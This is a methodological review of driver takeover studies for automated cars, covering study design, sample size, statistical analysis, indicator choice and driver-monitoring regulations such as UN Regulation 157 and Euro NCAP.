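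A newer study makes the comparison with a baseline easy. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave 113 people a short training drive and then a single difficult takeover each. The car was following another vehicle at 110 km/h while the driver read a text on a side screen. The vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car 8 seconds ahead, while two faster cars approached in the left lane. The first of them was in the driver's blind spot within 3 seconds. Fifty drivers hit something and 63 did not.

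The researchers took 15 measures outside the simulator drive, including age, mileage and tests of memory, attention and self-control, and tried to predict from them who would crash. They compared all 32,767 possible combinations of these measures and chose the best.

| Method | Wrong predictions out of 113 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no collision | 50 | 55.8% |
| All 15 measures | 45 | 60.2% |
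| Best combination, with five measures | 33 | 70.8% |

The full set of measures did barely better than always predicting no collision. The best combination did clearly better, but Schnebelen and colleagues picked it from 32,767 candidates, so some of its success is luck. They tested each prediction on a driver the model had not seen, but they used the same test to choose the model and to report its accuracy. They also shuffled the five chosen measures among drivers 10,000 times, and no shuffled version did as well, which suggests that the five measures are related to success in this group. However, they didn't repeat the search on shuffled data, so this doesn't show how accurate a combination the search would find by chance.

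In the chosen combination, people with better memory for positions, better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage were more likely to avoid a collision, but surprisingly, people with better self-control in the tests were more likely to crash. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that drivers with better self-control concentrated harder on the text and found it more difficult to stop reading. This is plausible, but it needs testing on new drivers. The model was also worst at identifying the most important group, the drivers who crashed, and found only 30 of the 50.

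Situation awareness did differ between drivers who crashed and those who did not. After the drive, participants placed the cars they had seen on a picture of the road and estimated each car's speed. Those who had avoided a collision scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, which means a randomly chosen driver from that group would outscore one from the other group about 61% of the time. Hindsight probably narrowed this difference, because most drivers who crashed hit the first of the fast cars and so would almost certainly have remembered it.

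This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that awareness added little to the prediction of takeover quality. But awareness matters more when drivers have other traffic to deal with. Their drivers had the lane to themselves in a third of the takeovers, while everyone in the French experiment had to find a gap between two fast cars. Collisions are also a more direct sign of danger than a large steering angle.

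Body signals are also hard to use for prediction because they differ so much between people. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026) describes tests of four drivers wearing a wrist sensor in a real Level 2 car. Even in this small group, the signal patterns related to awareness of the road varied substantially, and the researchers conclude that monitoring systems have to adapt to each person. A car could learn its owner's normal heart rate and skin conductance over many drives, but it would have far fewer examples of that owner's bad takeovers, since most people will rarely have one.

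## Planning a study that can show a difference

Most effects that researchers have measured in drivers around a takeover are small, so a study with too few drivers will often miss them. Before recruiting, a team that wants to compare two warning sounds can estimate how many drivers it needs.

### How many drivers to recruit

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none. They also aim for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. The third ingredient is the effect size. When the same people try both sounds, this is the average difference between the sounds divided by the standard deviation of the individual drivers' differences. The number of drivers is then roughly:

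drivers needed = 7.84 / effect size²

The 7.84 in the formula is 2.80 squared, and 2.80 is 1.96 + 0.84. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is how much an average typically varies from one study to the next. The true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors out for 80% of studies to reach that threshold. For small samples, the formula gives about two drivers too few.

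Du and colleagues compared time budgets of 4 and 7 seconds in each second after the takeover request. These tests included only 91 of their 102 drivers, so the last column allows for the same loss.

| Signal | Effect size | Drivers needed | Drivers to recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinks, second 4 | 0.48 | 34 | 39 |
| Skin conductance, second 7 | 0.34 | 68 | 77 |
| Blinks, second 2 | 0.31 | 82 | 92 |
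| Skin conductance, second 5 | 0.25 | 126 | 142 |
| Blinks, second 3 | 0.19 | 218 | 245 |

Planning for 34 drivers would be risky because a new study may find an effect smaller than 0.48. The effect on blinks went from 0.31 to 0.19 to 0.48 in three successive seconds. A real change in blinking would probably be smoother, so chance may account for part of the 0.48. Each driver also had up to four takeovers with each time budget. If the values are averages over those takeovers, as seems likely, a study with one takeover per condition would find smaller effects. The difference between two warning sounds may also have a smaller effect than the difference between time budgets of 4 and 7 seconds.

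Pooled results depend less on luck but can still be imprecise. Kerautret and colleagues found an average effect of 0.42 for stress on heart rate. A study planned around that average would need 45 drivers, but the ends of the effect's confidence interval give 400 and 17. These numbers hold only if a driver's scores in the two conditions correlate at about 0.5, because the effect was calculated by dividing by the spread between people. Pupil diameter had an effect of 0.46, but this came from only three studies and its interval ran from 0.02 to 0.90.

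It is often better to start from the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. Suppose the team would adopt the new sound only if it lowered workload ratings by at least 5 points, and the difference between each driver's two ratings has a standard deviation of 15. The effect size is then 0.33, and the team needs 71 drivers who each hear both sounds. If each driver hears only one sound, the study needs about four times as many people in total, again assuming a correlation of 0.5 between a driver's two ratings.

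### Lost data

Du and colleagues lost 16% of their takeovers to technical faults and motion sickness. Liang and colleagues lost 9% because of faulty equipment, incomplete questionnaires, and drivers who took over too early or forgot to press the takeover button.

Computer freezes are mostly random, so losing takeovers to them only makes the results less precise. But a driver who forgets to press the button may have been overwhelmed. If drivers forget more often after a hard memory task, deleting those takeovers makes the task look easier than it was.

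Deleting the data from crashes is worse. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, the researchers ended the experiment after a collision and deleted the data. Suppose 50 drivers try both warning sounds, and 10 crash with the old one but only 2 with the new one. Drivers rate their workload at 80 if they crash and 40 if they don't. The average ratings are 48 for the old sound and 41.6 for the new one. Without the crashes, both averages are 40, and the new sound's advantage disappears.

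Drivers who never respond to a takeover request tend to be missing from the data, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2019 meta-analysis of 129 takeover-time studies.

Recruitment criteria can exclude relevant drivers. Liang and colleagues recruited only people who could drive without glasses, presumably because participants had to wear eye-tracking glasses. Their results may not hold for the many older drivers who need glasses to see the road.

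The team should decide before the study which takeovers it will exclude, and report how many it lost with each sound. Drivers who crash should still fill in the questionnaire, and the crash should count as a result. If the losses are uneven, the team can check whether its conclusion depends on the missing data by repeating the analysis with the worst plausible value in place of each missing one.

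### What changes with practice

Several takeovers per driver give more data for the same recruiting effort. If the measured difference between sounds varied across drivers only because of random error, four takeovers with each sound instead of one would halve the standard deviation of that difference. An effect size of 0.25 would become 0.5, and the study would need 32 drivers instead of 126. The real gain is smaller, because drivers also differ in how strongly they react to a new sound, and averaging does not remove those differences.

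A drawback of testing each driver more than once is that drivers learn. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people took over about 1.0 second faster the second time than the first, while other traffic added only about 0.5 seconds. If a team always played the old warning sound first, it could mistake the gain from practice for a benefit of the new sound.

Teams usually deal with this by varying the order of the conditions. In a Latin square, each condition comes equally often in each position, so practice affects all conditions alike. Du and colleagues used one, as did Liang and colleagues. But later takeovers are still less surprising, because by the eighth, drivers know that the car will ask them to take over and roughly what they will have to do.

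Participants may even know when the takeover request will come. In the meta-analysis, people who could anticipate the request took over about 0.5 seconds faster. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, every request came after about 90 seconds of the memory task, so students could have learned to expect it. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the Delft researchers avoided a fixed interval by issuing the request at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. Drivers still knew that it would come within a minute, whereas someone in a Level 3 car might watch a film for an hour before a request.

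Practice changes different indicators in different directions. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations* (Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues, 2021), people drove manually, and a gym ball one metre wide rolled across the road without warning at kilometre 6 and again at kilometre 12. In the simulator, heart rate was about 4 beats per minute higher at the first ball than at the second, but drivers braked harder at the second. Skin conductance rose slightly from the first half of the drive to the second, with or without a ball. In takeovers, practice seems to reduce braking instead. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* cites a simulator study in which people braked less with repeated exposure, and another on real roads in which they took over faster.

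There is less evidence on ratings. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, drivers who used a Level 3 motorway system several times felt less need to monitor it, paid less attention to the road, and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that occupied both hands. So practice can make drivers respond faster to a request even though familiarity with the system leaves them less prepared for it.

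A practice drive affects what a study can show. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that almost all began with a practice drive, usually including some changes between automated and manual driving. Practice is sensible because people who are still getting used to the pedals add noise to the data. But if the practice includes a takeover request, the first takeover the researchers record is the driver's second.

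For realism, Schnebelen and colleagues gave each of their 113 drivers a single critical takeover, because such events should be rare on real roads. This made their estimates less precise. A team with 50 drivers can get some realism and some precision by giving everyone several takeovers and also analysing the first one separately. In that first takeover, 25 drivers hear each sound, so the study has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The team can still check whether the difference in the first takeover is in the same direction as in the later ones.

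### Simulator or real road

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators are safe, and the experimenter can repeat the same traffic for every participant. A simulator has absolute validity if it produces the same values as driving on the road. It has relative validity if the values differ but the conditions rank in the same order, which is enough for choosing between two warning sounds.

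Gemonet and colleagues tested the same hazard, a ball, in a real car and in a simulator. Twenty-eight people first drove the car on a closed circuit and, a few weeks later, a simulator with a moving platform. Another 13 drove only the simulator. When no ball appeared, body signals were similar in both settings. When one did, heart rate rose by about 5 beats per minute in the real car and skin conductance also rose, but there was no comparable reaction in the simulator. However, drivers braked more often in the simulator.

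The simulator's moving platform was evidently not enough to make the ball frightening. Drivers know that nothing in a simulator can hurt them, so a team that finds no rise in heart rate there cannot conclude that drivers would be calm during a takeover on the road.

Workload ratings did not differ between the real car and the simulator. This is weaker evidence of similar workload than it seems, because people filled in the questionnaire after a drive of about 20 minutes, and the two balls took up only a few seconds of it.

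Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, also found similar workload ratings between 26 people in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla on a British motorway. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked drivers to switch the automation on or off when they felt it was safe. The median time to take back control was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 seconds in the simulator. With such small groups, the study had 80% power only for differences of about one standard deviation or more, so quite a large difference in ratings could have gone undetected.

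Real danger may have made the Tesla drivers faster, but they also had an easier way to take over. They could brake, steer or push a stalk, while people in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen. The Tesla drivers had also received extra training and knew other driver assistance systems.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that the simulator has relative validity, mainly because takeover times in the simulator and on the road correlated at 0.97. But they sorted both lists of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, which almost guarantees a high correlation because both lists then rise together. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape. It doesn't show that a design with faster takeovers in the simulator also has faster takeovers on the road.

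Other comparisons of heart rate are more favourable to simulators. *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) cites one in which heart rate was higher on the road but the simulator had relative validity. In *Research on the effectiveness of a intersection risk warning system*, heart rate rose in a similar pattern at a real intersection and in a simulation of it. These results are consistent with those of Gemonet and colleagues if simulators reproduce the demands of ordinary driving better than the fear of a sudden hazard.

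Light, motion and vibration affect the measurements as well as the driver. A projected road is dimmer than a sunny one, which changes pupil size. In a simulator without a moving platform, hard braking does not press drivers against their seat belts, so their comfort ratings may miss what makes a takeover unpleasant. Vibration in real cars disturbs electrodes. Simulators can make people sick, and sickness can change heart rate. In the study by Gemonet and colleagues, sickness scores roughly doubled or tripled during the simulator drives. Liang and colleagues issued takeover requests only on straight roads to limit sickness, so their results do not cover bends.

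A closed track is a useful compromise. A gym ball cannot damage the car or injure the driver, but it can startle people in a way that a simulated van may not. A team could compare many warning sounds in the simulator, then test the best two on the track.

### Rules for the analysis

Suppose the new warning sound has exactly the same effect as the old one, and the team compares them on 20 indicators, from blink rate to lane weaving. With a 5% error rate for each test, it should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false finding. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the team reports only a significant result, such as a lower heart rate, it will present a chance difference as a benefit of the new sound.

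The simplest protection against false positives from testing many indicators is to name one primary indicator and its time window before collecting data, for example "average fast skin conductance from 5 to 10 seconds after the takeover request". The team tests this indicator at the 5% significance level and describes everything else as exploratory.

If several indicators matter equally, the team can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of indicators. With 20 indicators, each is tested at 0.25% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, but it raises the 7.84 in the sample size formula to about 14.9. For an effect size of 0.34, the study then needs 130 drivers instead of 68. The Holm method gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. It tests the smallest p-value (the chance of a difference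 at least this large if there were no real one) against 0.05/20, the next against 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

Testing each second separately creates the same problem. Du and colleagues found differences in skin conductance in seconds 5 to 9, with p-values between 0.002 and 0.022. They do not report how many seconds they tested or any correction for multiple tests. If they tested 10 seconds, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005, and the differences in seconds 6 to 8 remain significant. If they tested 30, the threshold is 0.0017 and none of the differences are significant.

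A Bonferroni correction is too strict here, since neighbouring seconds are closely related and five significant seconds in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. A permutation test handles this better. The researchers swap the two conditions at random for some of the drivers, find the longest run of significant seconds, and repeat this thousands of times. If runs of five seconds rarely appear in the shuffled data, the observed run is probably not due to chance. Du and colleagues called their study exploratory, and its best use is to suggest a time window for the next study.

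The analysis must also account for similarities among takeovers by the same driver. Suppose 50 drivers each take over eight times, 25 of them with the old sound and 25 with the new one. If stable differences between drivers account for half of the variation, the 400 takeovers provide only about as much information as 89 takeovers by different drivers. Treating all 400 as independent makes it more likely that the test will show a difference between the sounds when there is none.

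A mixed model avoids this by estimating a separate level for each driver. For the warning sounds, it could look like this:

heart rate change = overall average + effect of the sound + effect of practice + driver's own level + remaining error

The effect of practice depends on how many takeovers the driver has already done. If each driver hears both sounds, the model should also let the effect of the sound vary between drivers. Otherwise it treats a strong reaction in a few drivers as if all drivers shared it, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

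A few very slow drivers can dominate an average takeover time, so a team can analyse the logarithms of the times instead. Zhang and colleagues found that the logarithm of takeover time fitted their model better than the time itself. The team can still report how long the slowest drivers took. In the Tesla study, the median takeover took about 3 seconds, but the slowest took more than 15.

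## Choosing indicators for a given purpose

A study can have enough drivers and a careful analysis and still answer the wrong question, if the team chose its indicators before it knew what it had to decide. It is safer to settle six things, in this order, before the first driver arrives:

1. State the decision the study must inform. "We will replace the old warning sound if the new one makes takeovers less demanding" is a decision, but "we want to see how drivers react" is not.
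2. Name the driver state that matters for the decision, such as workload or drowsiness.
3. Fix the time window in which that state matters.
4. Pick one primary indicator that can measure the state in that window.
5. Add one indicator from another category as a check.
6. Write down what to conclude if the two disagree.

Naming the state is hard because a word like "readiness" covers several states. Besides drowsiness, mind wandering and situation awareness, ISO lists attentiveness and receptivity (roughly, the ability to notice a signal and respond to it). ISO treats knowledge, trust and age separately, as attributes of the driver. A team should balance these attributes across groups rather than look for a momentary indicator of them.

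Checking the time window rules out more indicators than any other step. Heart rate variability, PERCLOS and the detection response task need a minute or more of data, so they can describe the automated phase but not a 7-second takeover.

The check can either measure the same state in another way or catch the mistake that the primary indicator is most likely to cause. Catching that mistake is usually more useful for workload, because ratings, body signals and added tasks agree so poorly that a disagreement between them proves little.

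The sixth step matters because indicators often disagree even when a design works. Suppose a new sound truly improves two unrelated indicators, and the study has 80% power for each. Both results will be significant in 64% of such studies, and only one will be significant in 32%. Without a rule for disagreements, a team will be tempted to believe the result it prefers.

### Four guidelines and their limits

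Liang and colleagues end their comparison of human-related indicators with four guidelines: cross-check measures from different categories, use standard instruments, validate body signals, and clarify how the driver's states relate to each other.

Cross-checking indicators reduces false detections, but it also makes real improvements harder to detect. If two independent indicators each have a 5% false-positive rate and the team requires both to be significant, the chance of a false finding drops to 0.25%. If each has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, the chance that both detect it is only 64%. Whether to require both depends on which error is worse for the decision at hand, so the team has to settle what it is deciding before it chooses indicators.

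Standard instruments make studies comparable, but a standard questionnaire may not fit a takeover. *AV-TLX for measuring (mental) workload while driving AVs* (2025) adapts the NASA Task Load Index into a 19-question form for automated vehicles, with seven questions about the takeover. In a test with 25 people, those seven questions averaged 3.2 on a 7-point scale, which the article converts to about 45 out of 100. It compares this with about 59 in an earlier Level 3 study that used a 21-point scale.

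The conversion divides 3.2 by 7, which gives 46 out of 100. If the scale starts at 1, as such scales usually do, this method would score the lowest possible answer as 14, and the correct conversion is (3.2 − 1) / 6, or 37. The 9-point difference is larger than the 5 points that might decide between two warning sounds. A team comparing its own designs can avoid the problem by using one questionnaire throughout and not converting its scores. For most takeover studies, the Raw TLX with a fixed instruction about which seconds to rate is the better choice because far more researchers have used it.

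Liang and colleagues call for research into how body signals relate to mental states and for better methods of removing noise. Only the first can settle whether a signal is valid, because skin conductance reflects arousal however clean the recording is. Du and colleagues recommend body signals because they can track workload, emotions, attention and situation awareness continuously, but this range makes it hard to tell which of these a single rise reflects.

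A team can do a small part of the validation itself by adding a condition that should certainly produce a response. In a comparison of two sounds, that could be a few takeovers with a 4-second time budget. If skin conductance is no higher with 4 seconds than with 7, the recording isn't sensitive enough, and finding no difference between the sounds isn't evidence that they have the same effect.

The fourth guideline concerns states that depend on each other, such as workload, comfort and trust. Liang and colleagues suggest structural equation models to work out the order of influence. Researchers choose the direction of the arrows in these models themselves, so a planned experiment gives better evidence. Sketching the assumed chain first, for example from the sound to workload to mirror checks to safety, helps show which link the study tests and which links are only assumed.

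### One combined score

Merging the indicators into a single score would remove disagreements between them. TOPS was an early attempt at this. Liang and colleagues want a composite score for research on time budgets that would combine measures such as minimum time to collision with ratings of workload, comfort and satisfaction. They suggest basing the weights on the design goals or on participants' preferences, collected through pairwise comparisons as in the NASA Task Load Index.

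Suppose a team scores two takeover designs from 0 to 1 on safety and comfort (the numbers are invented).

| Design | Safety | Comfort | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A ranks higher if the team gives safety a weight above 0.6, such as 0.7, and B ranks higher if the weight is below 0.6, such as 0.4. The two tie at 0.6.

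Fixing the weights in advance doesn't fully solve this, because the result also depends on how each score is scaled. Suppose the safety score is the minimum time to collision divided by 5 seconds. Drivers kept 3 seconds with design A and 1 second with design B, so the safety scores are 0.6 and 0.2. If the team had divided by 10 seconds instead, the safety scores would be 0.3 and 0.1. With the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A would get 0.24 and B 0.28, so B would win even though the drivers behaved the same.

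Asking participants for the weights replaces one problem with another. With two components, participants compare only one pair, so each person gives one component the full weight and the other none. If 30 of 50 people pick safety, its average weight is 0.6 and the designs tie. Another 50 people from the same population could easily give an average anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.74. *Multidimensional evaluation for drivers takeover performance* (2026) covers three components, which are safety, stability and comfort. A person who compares these three in pairs and chooses consistently always gives weights of two thirds, one third and zero, so one component drops out.

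The more serious problem with any weighted average is that it lets comfort make up for danger. ISO counts a minimum time to collision of 1 second as a near miss. It works better to set a minimum requirement, for example that designs keep the time to collision above 1.5 seconds, and to compare comfort only among the designs that meet it. Here A passes and B fails. But A's comfort score is 0.1, so the sensible conclusion is that neither design is ready, which neither total shows.

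### Comparing two takeover requests in a simulator

The comparison of warning sounds shows how the six steps fit together. The team will adopt the new sound if it makes the takeover in front of the broken-down van less demanding without making it less safe. The state to measure is workload, and the measurement window runs from the tone until the driver is steering steadily again. The primary indicator is the Raw TLX, because it is the only workload measure that can cover only those seconds without disturbing the driver.

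A low difficulty rating is most misleading when the takeover felt easy because the driver skipped something. This can be checked with the share of takeovers in which the driver changes lanes without first looking in the mirror. The share is calculated over all takeovers, including those in which the driver only brakes, so that the comparison isn't limited to drivers who chose to change lanes.

| Seconds after the request | What happens | What the team does |
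|---|---|---|
| −120 to 0 | The driver watches a film | Leaves the driver alone |
| 0 | The tone sounds, with the van 233 metres ahead | Starts the rating window and the search for mirror glances |
| 0.8 | The driver looks up | Notes the time of the first glance at the road |
| 1 to 2.9 | The driver looks at the road and perhaps the mirror | Counts glances at the mirror |
| 2.9 | The driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees, with 137 metres left | Notes the takeover time and stops counting glances |
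| 2.9 to 5.9 | The car changes lanes | Asks nothing and plays no test tones |
| 5 to 10 | Fast skin conductance is near its peak | Uses it only for exploration, if at all |
| 7 | The car would have reached the van | Keeps recording |
| About 11 | Steering becomes steady | Ends the period that the driver will rate |
| 11 to 13 | Speed becomes steady | Keeps recording |
| 15 | The simulation pauses | Hands over the Raw TLX |

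The timings combine averages from several experiments, so a real driver may be seconds earlier or later. The pause should come at the same second for both sounds, or drivers will rate one of them from a fresher memory. If the driver brakes first and changes lanes later, the search for mirror glances continues until the first steering input.

*Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022), a simulator study of takeover warnings, is a useful model because it assigned each measure to a question. It used reaction time and lane deviation to assess takeover behaviour, and gaze to assess situation awareness. For stress and workload, it used skin conductance peaks, pNN50 (a measure of heart rate variability) and the Driving Activity Load Index.

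Three measures used for one question can give three different answers, so one of them has to be primary. pNN50, the share of successive heartbeat intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds, would be a poor choice for a takeover. A 7-second time budget contains only six or seven pairs of successive intervals, so a single pair can change the result by about 15 percentage points.

The team writes down its decision rule before collecting data. If 71 drivers each hear both sounds, and the difference between their two ratings has a standard deviation of 15 points, a drop of at least about 3.5 points is statistically significant.

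- If workload does not drop significantly, the old sound stays, whatever the mirror glances show.
- If workload drops and unchecked lane changes are no more common, the team adopts the new sound.
- If workload drops but unchecked lane changes become more common by 5 percentage points or more, the sound goes to a second test, in which trained raters score the videos.

The third rule is cautious because 71 drivers are few for counting rare mistakes. Suppose 15 drivers change lanes without checking only with the new sound, and 8 do so only with the old one. The rate of unchecked lane changes is then 10 percentage points higher with the new sound, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points lower to 23 points higher. The difference is not statistically significant, and a team that took that to mean "no difference" could put a dangerous sound into its cars.

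### How a non-driving task affects readiness

To decide whether drivers may write emails or only watch films while the car drives, a carmaker needs to know how much spare mental capacity they have in the last two minutes before the takeover request. Response time in the detection response task is a suitable indicator because it reflects spare capacity and, with a vibration every 3 to 5 seconds, gives about 30 responses per driver in two minutes.

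Share of time looking at the road is a good check because it covers a different part of readiness than the response to the vibration does. Someone on a phone call may respond slowly with their eyes on the road, while someone scrolling through photos may respond quickly but see nothing outside. A driver needs both visual and mental attention to take over, so an activity should count as more demanding if either indicator is clearly worse. Testing both indicators at 5% would raise the false alarm rate to almost 10%, so the team should test each at 2.5%.

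Neither result is enough to ban an activity, because busier drivers in the Munich experiments mostly took over as well as the others, at least in simple situations. The team should therefore end each drive with a takeover that requires a look in the mirror, and restrict email only if those takeovers are worse. The indicators can then help explain why, which affects the choice of remedy. A display that shows the traffic might help drivers who were looking elsewhere, but probably not drivers who were mentally distracted.

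Running half of the drives without the vibrations shows whether the vibrations change the takeovers. The team should avoid a single workload rating after the takeover, because it would combine the workload from the email with that from the manoeuvre. They should also avoid PERCLOS, because looking down at a phone distorts it.

### A road test with a prototype

On a public road, the team can't freeze the traffic, repeat a hazard, control the lighting or stage a near miss. It can realistically decide whether drivers look around enough before they act to justify moving the prototype to a larger trial. The relevant state is situation awareness, or at least its first level, and the window runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input.

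The primary indicator is the share of takeovers in which the driver looked at everything the situation required, such as the mirror before moving out. Two people should code this from video, because the infrared system in the review by Wu and colleagues was at most 83% accurate. With 20 drivers and six takeovers each, it would misjudge at least 20 of 120 takeovers, even if each needed only one judgement. At ten minutes per takeover for each coder, coding by hand takes 40 hours in total, which is manageable for a study of this size.

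The simplest check is for the experimenter to ask aloud, once the car is steady, how demanding the takeover was on a scale from 1 to 9. Drivers who looked properly but found the takeover very demanding may need more time, so the team should test a longer time budget. Drivers who didn't check the mirror and found the takeover easy are more worrying, and the team should trust the video over their rating.

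If the decision is about stress, it is better studied on the road than in the simulator. In the experiment with the gym ball, heart rate rose clearly only in the real car. The team should use chest electrodes and leave out pupil size and wristbands. It should also not rely on its own test drivers, who know when the system tends to fail and will look up early.

### Monitoring drivers in production cars

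A production Level 3 car has to check continuously whether the person in the driver's seat can still serve as the fallback. Current rules require it to check only that the person is available, which is a weaker condition than being ready to take over. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reviews these rules for the British agency that oversees driving and vehicle standards.

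UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The car must check that the driver is in position, belted and available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as operating a control, blinking, eye closure, or deliberate head or body movements. If the signs are missing, the car must warn the driver at once and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a takeover request.

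A driver who falls asleep just after the last sign could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request, and a car at 60 km/h covers 750 metres in that time. The automation is still driving, so this is not dangerous in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the broken-down van appears during those 45 seconds. Requiring two signs also protects less than it seems to, because blinking and eye closure are measured from the same camera image, and sunglasses can spoil both.

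Regulation 157 does not require any measure of workload, situation awareness or stress. A driver absorbed in an email still blinks and moves, and so counts as available. This is reasonable, because the technology for detecting whether a driver is mentally busy is much less mature, and because a long enough time budget can compensate for much of the difference between drivers. Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the time budgets that ten studies recommended. The remaining buffer averaged 6.0 seconds, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A buffer of that size can absorb an error of about a second in predicting how fast a busy driver will act, but it cannot make up for a driver being asleep.

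The same review is inconsistent about camera-based signals of visual attention. Its text describes them as consistently validated and ready for use, but its table gives them the lowest grade of evidence, "emerging", and notes that poor light and obstructions disturb them. Signals from the steering wheel and pedals have the highest grade, but they mostly appear after the driver has begun to take over.

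EU rules also require warnings for drowsiness and distraction, but these are meant for people who are driving. The rules let carmakers detect drowsiness from steering corrections alone, which doesn't work while the car steers itself. Carmakers must validate the system with at least ten people, but even if it detected drowsiness in all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%. The distraction warning starts when a driver looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, but a Level 3 driver watching a film is allowed to do that.

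These EU rules also forbid the two warning systems from identifying the person from biometric data. A car could learn its owner's normal blinking to improve its estimates, as research on personal baselines recommends, but under such a rule it would have to recognise the owner by the key or seat setting rather than the face.

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives cars safety star ratings, has a more detailed programme. Since January 2026, it has awarded up to 25 points for driver monitoring, compared with 2 in the 2023 version. Carmakers submit their own test results, and Euro NCAP makes spot checks in which a test driver acts out the driver states being monitored.

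| State | What counts | Recommended detection rate | Recommended limit on false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looking away from the road for 3 to 4 seconds | 80% | One in 20 hours |
| Short distractions | Repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds in 30 | 60% | One in 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the Karolinska scale | 40% | One in 2 hours |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds | 40% | One in 100 hours |
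| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 40% | One in 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no reaction to a warning within 3 seconds | 60% | One in 1,000 hours |

The recommended tests are too small to confirm some of these limits. For false alerts, Euro NCAP suggests 30 to 100 hours of normal driving by three people. A system that gives no false sleep alerts in 100 hours could still average one every 33 hours, six times the recommended limit.

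Euro NCAP designed the programme for cars that people drive, so its priorities are also wrong for Level 3. Distraction gets the highest detection rates, but it is permitted in a Level 3 car. Sleep matters most there, and a detector that finds 40% of sleeping drivers would leave the car without a fallback in the other 60% of cases. Deans and colleagues found no standard for testing driver monitoring in Level 3 cars. China's standard for attention monitoring, GB/T 41797, requires 95% accuracy in tests with a robot that closes its eyes, yawns, smokes or uses a phone, but it is also for conventional cars. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the Chinese government is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4.

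A carmaker that wants to do more than the minimum should use eyelid closure as the primary indicator, measured by a camera over seconds rather than half a minute. When the camera loses the eyes or detects that they are closed, the car should ask for a simple response, such as a button press. This prompt also tends to wake people. If the driver's eyes are open but the driver doesn't press the button, the car should assume that the driver is unavailable.

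### Approval and consumer tests

New UN rules will soon widen the framework. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported their adoption on 24 June. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a draft UN Regulation, provisionally number 185, for approving automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object, so in December 2026 it is not yet in force. Regulation 157 was also up for amendment in June, according to the Council of the EU, so a team should work from its latest text.

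A 2024 draft of the new regulation required cars that rely on a fallback user to assess continuously whether that person is available and able to resume driving. It is less clear exactly how they should do this. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulations, summarises a suggested guidance text that divides the area where the user has to look into zones, including the windscreen, each mirror and the side windows. Whether looking at one zone is enough depends on the situation. This matches the advice to record glances at the road and mirrors separately. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance document for the new rules was still under discussion in September.

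Japan's representative explained, in a meeting summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that the new UN rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks. Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). They will therefore have to choose much of their own evidence, and their choice of indicators becomes part of the argument that the system is safe. The motoring federation FIA points out, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that showing a vehicle can drive itself is not the same as showing that ordinary drivers can use it safely.

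An expert checklist is one quick way to assess a car. Alongside their meta-analysis, Yan and colleagues developed one for Level 3 systems up to 60 km/h. Six experts suggested requirements in interviews, and the researchers merged the 21 resulting items into 16.

| Category | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at Level 3 | 2 | The system checks at every moment who is responsible for driving |
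| Takeover request | 4 | The warning uses several senses |
| Interaction during the takeover | 5 | The system explains the reason for the request |
| Situations with moving obstacles | 2 | The system shows where a collision could happen |
| Mutual understanding | 2 | The driver can fully perceive and understand the request |
| After the takeover | 1 | The system helps to stabilise the steering |

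The expert answers each item with yes, no or not applicable. A category is "fulfilled" if every answer is yes, "satisfactory" with one no, and "not acceptable" with more than one. The expert then gives an overall rating, for which there is no formula.

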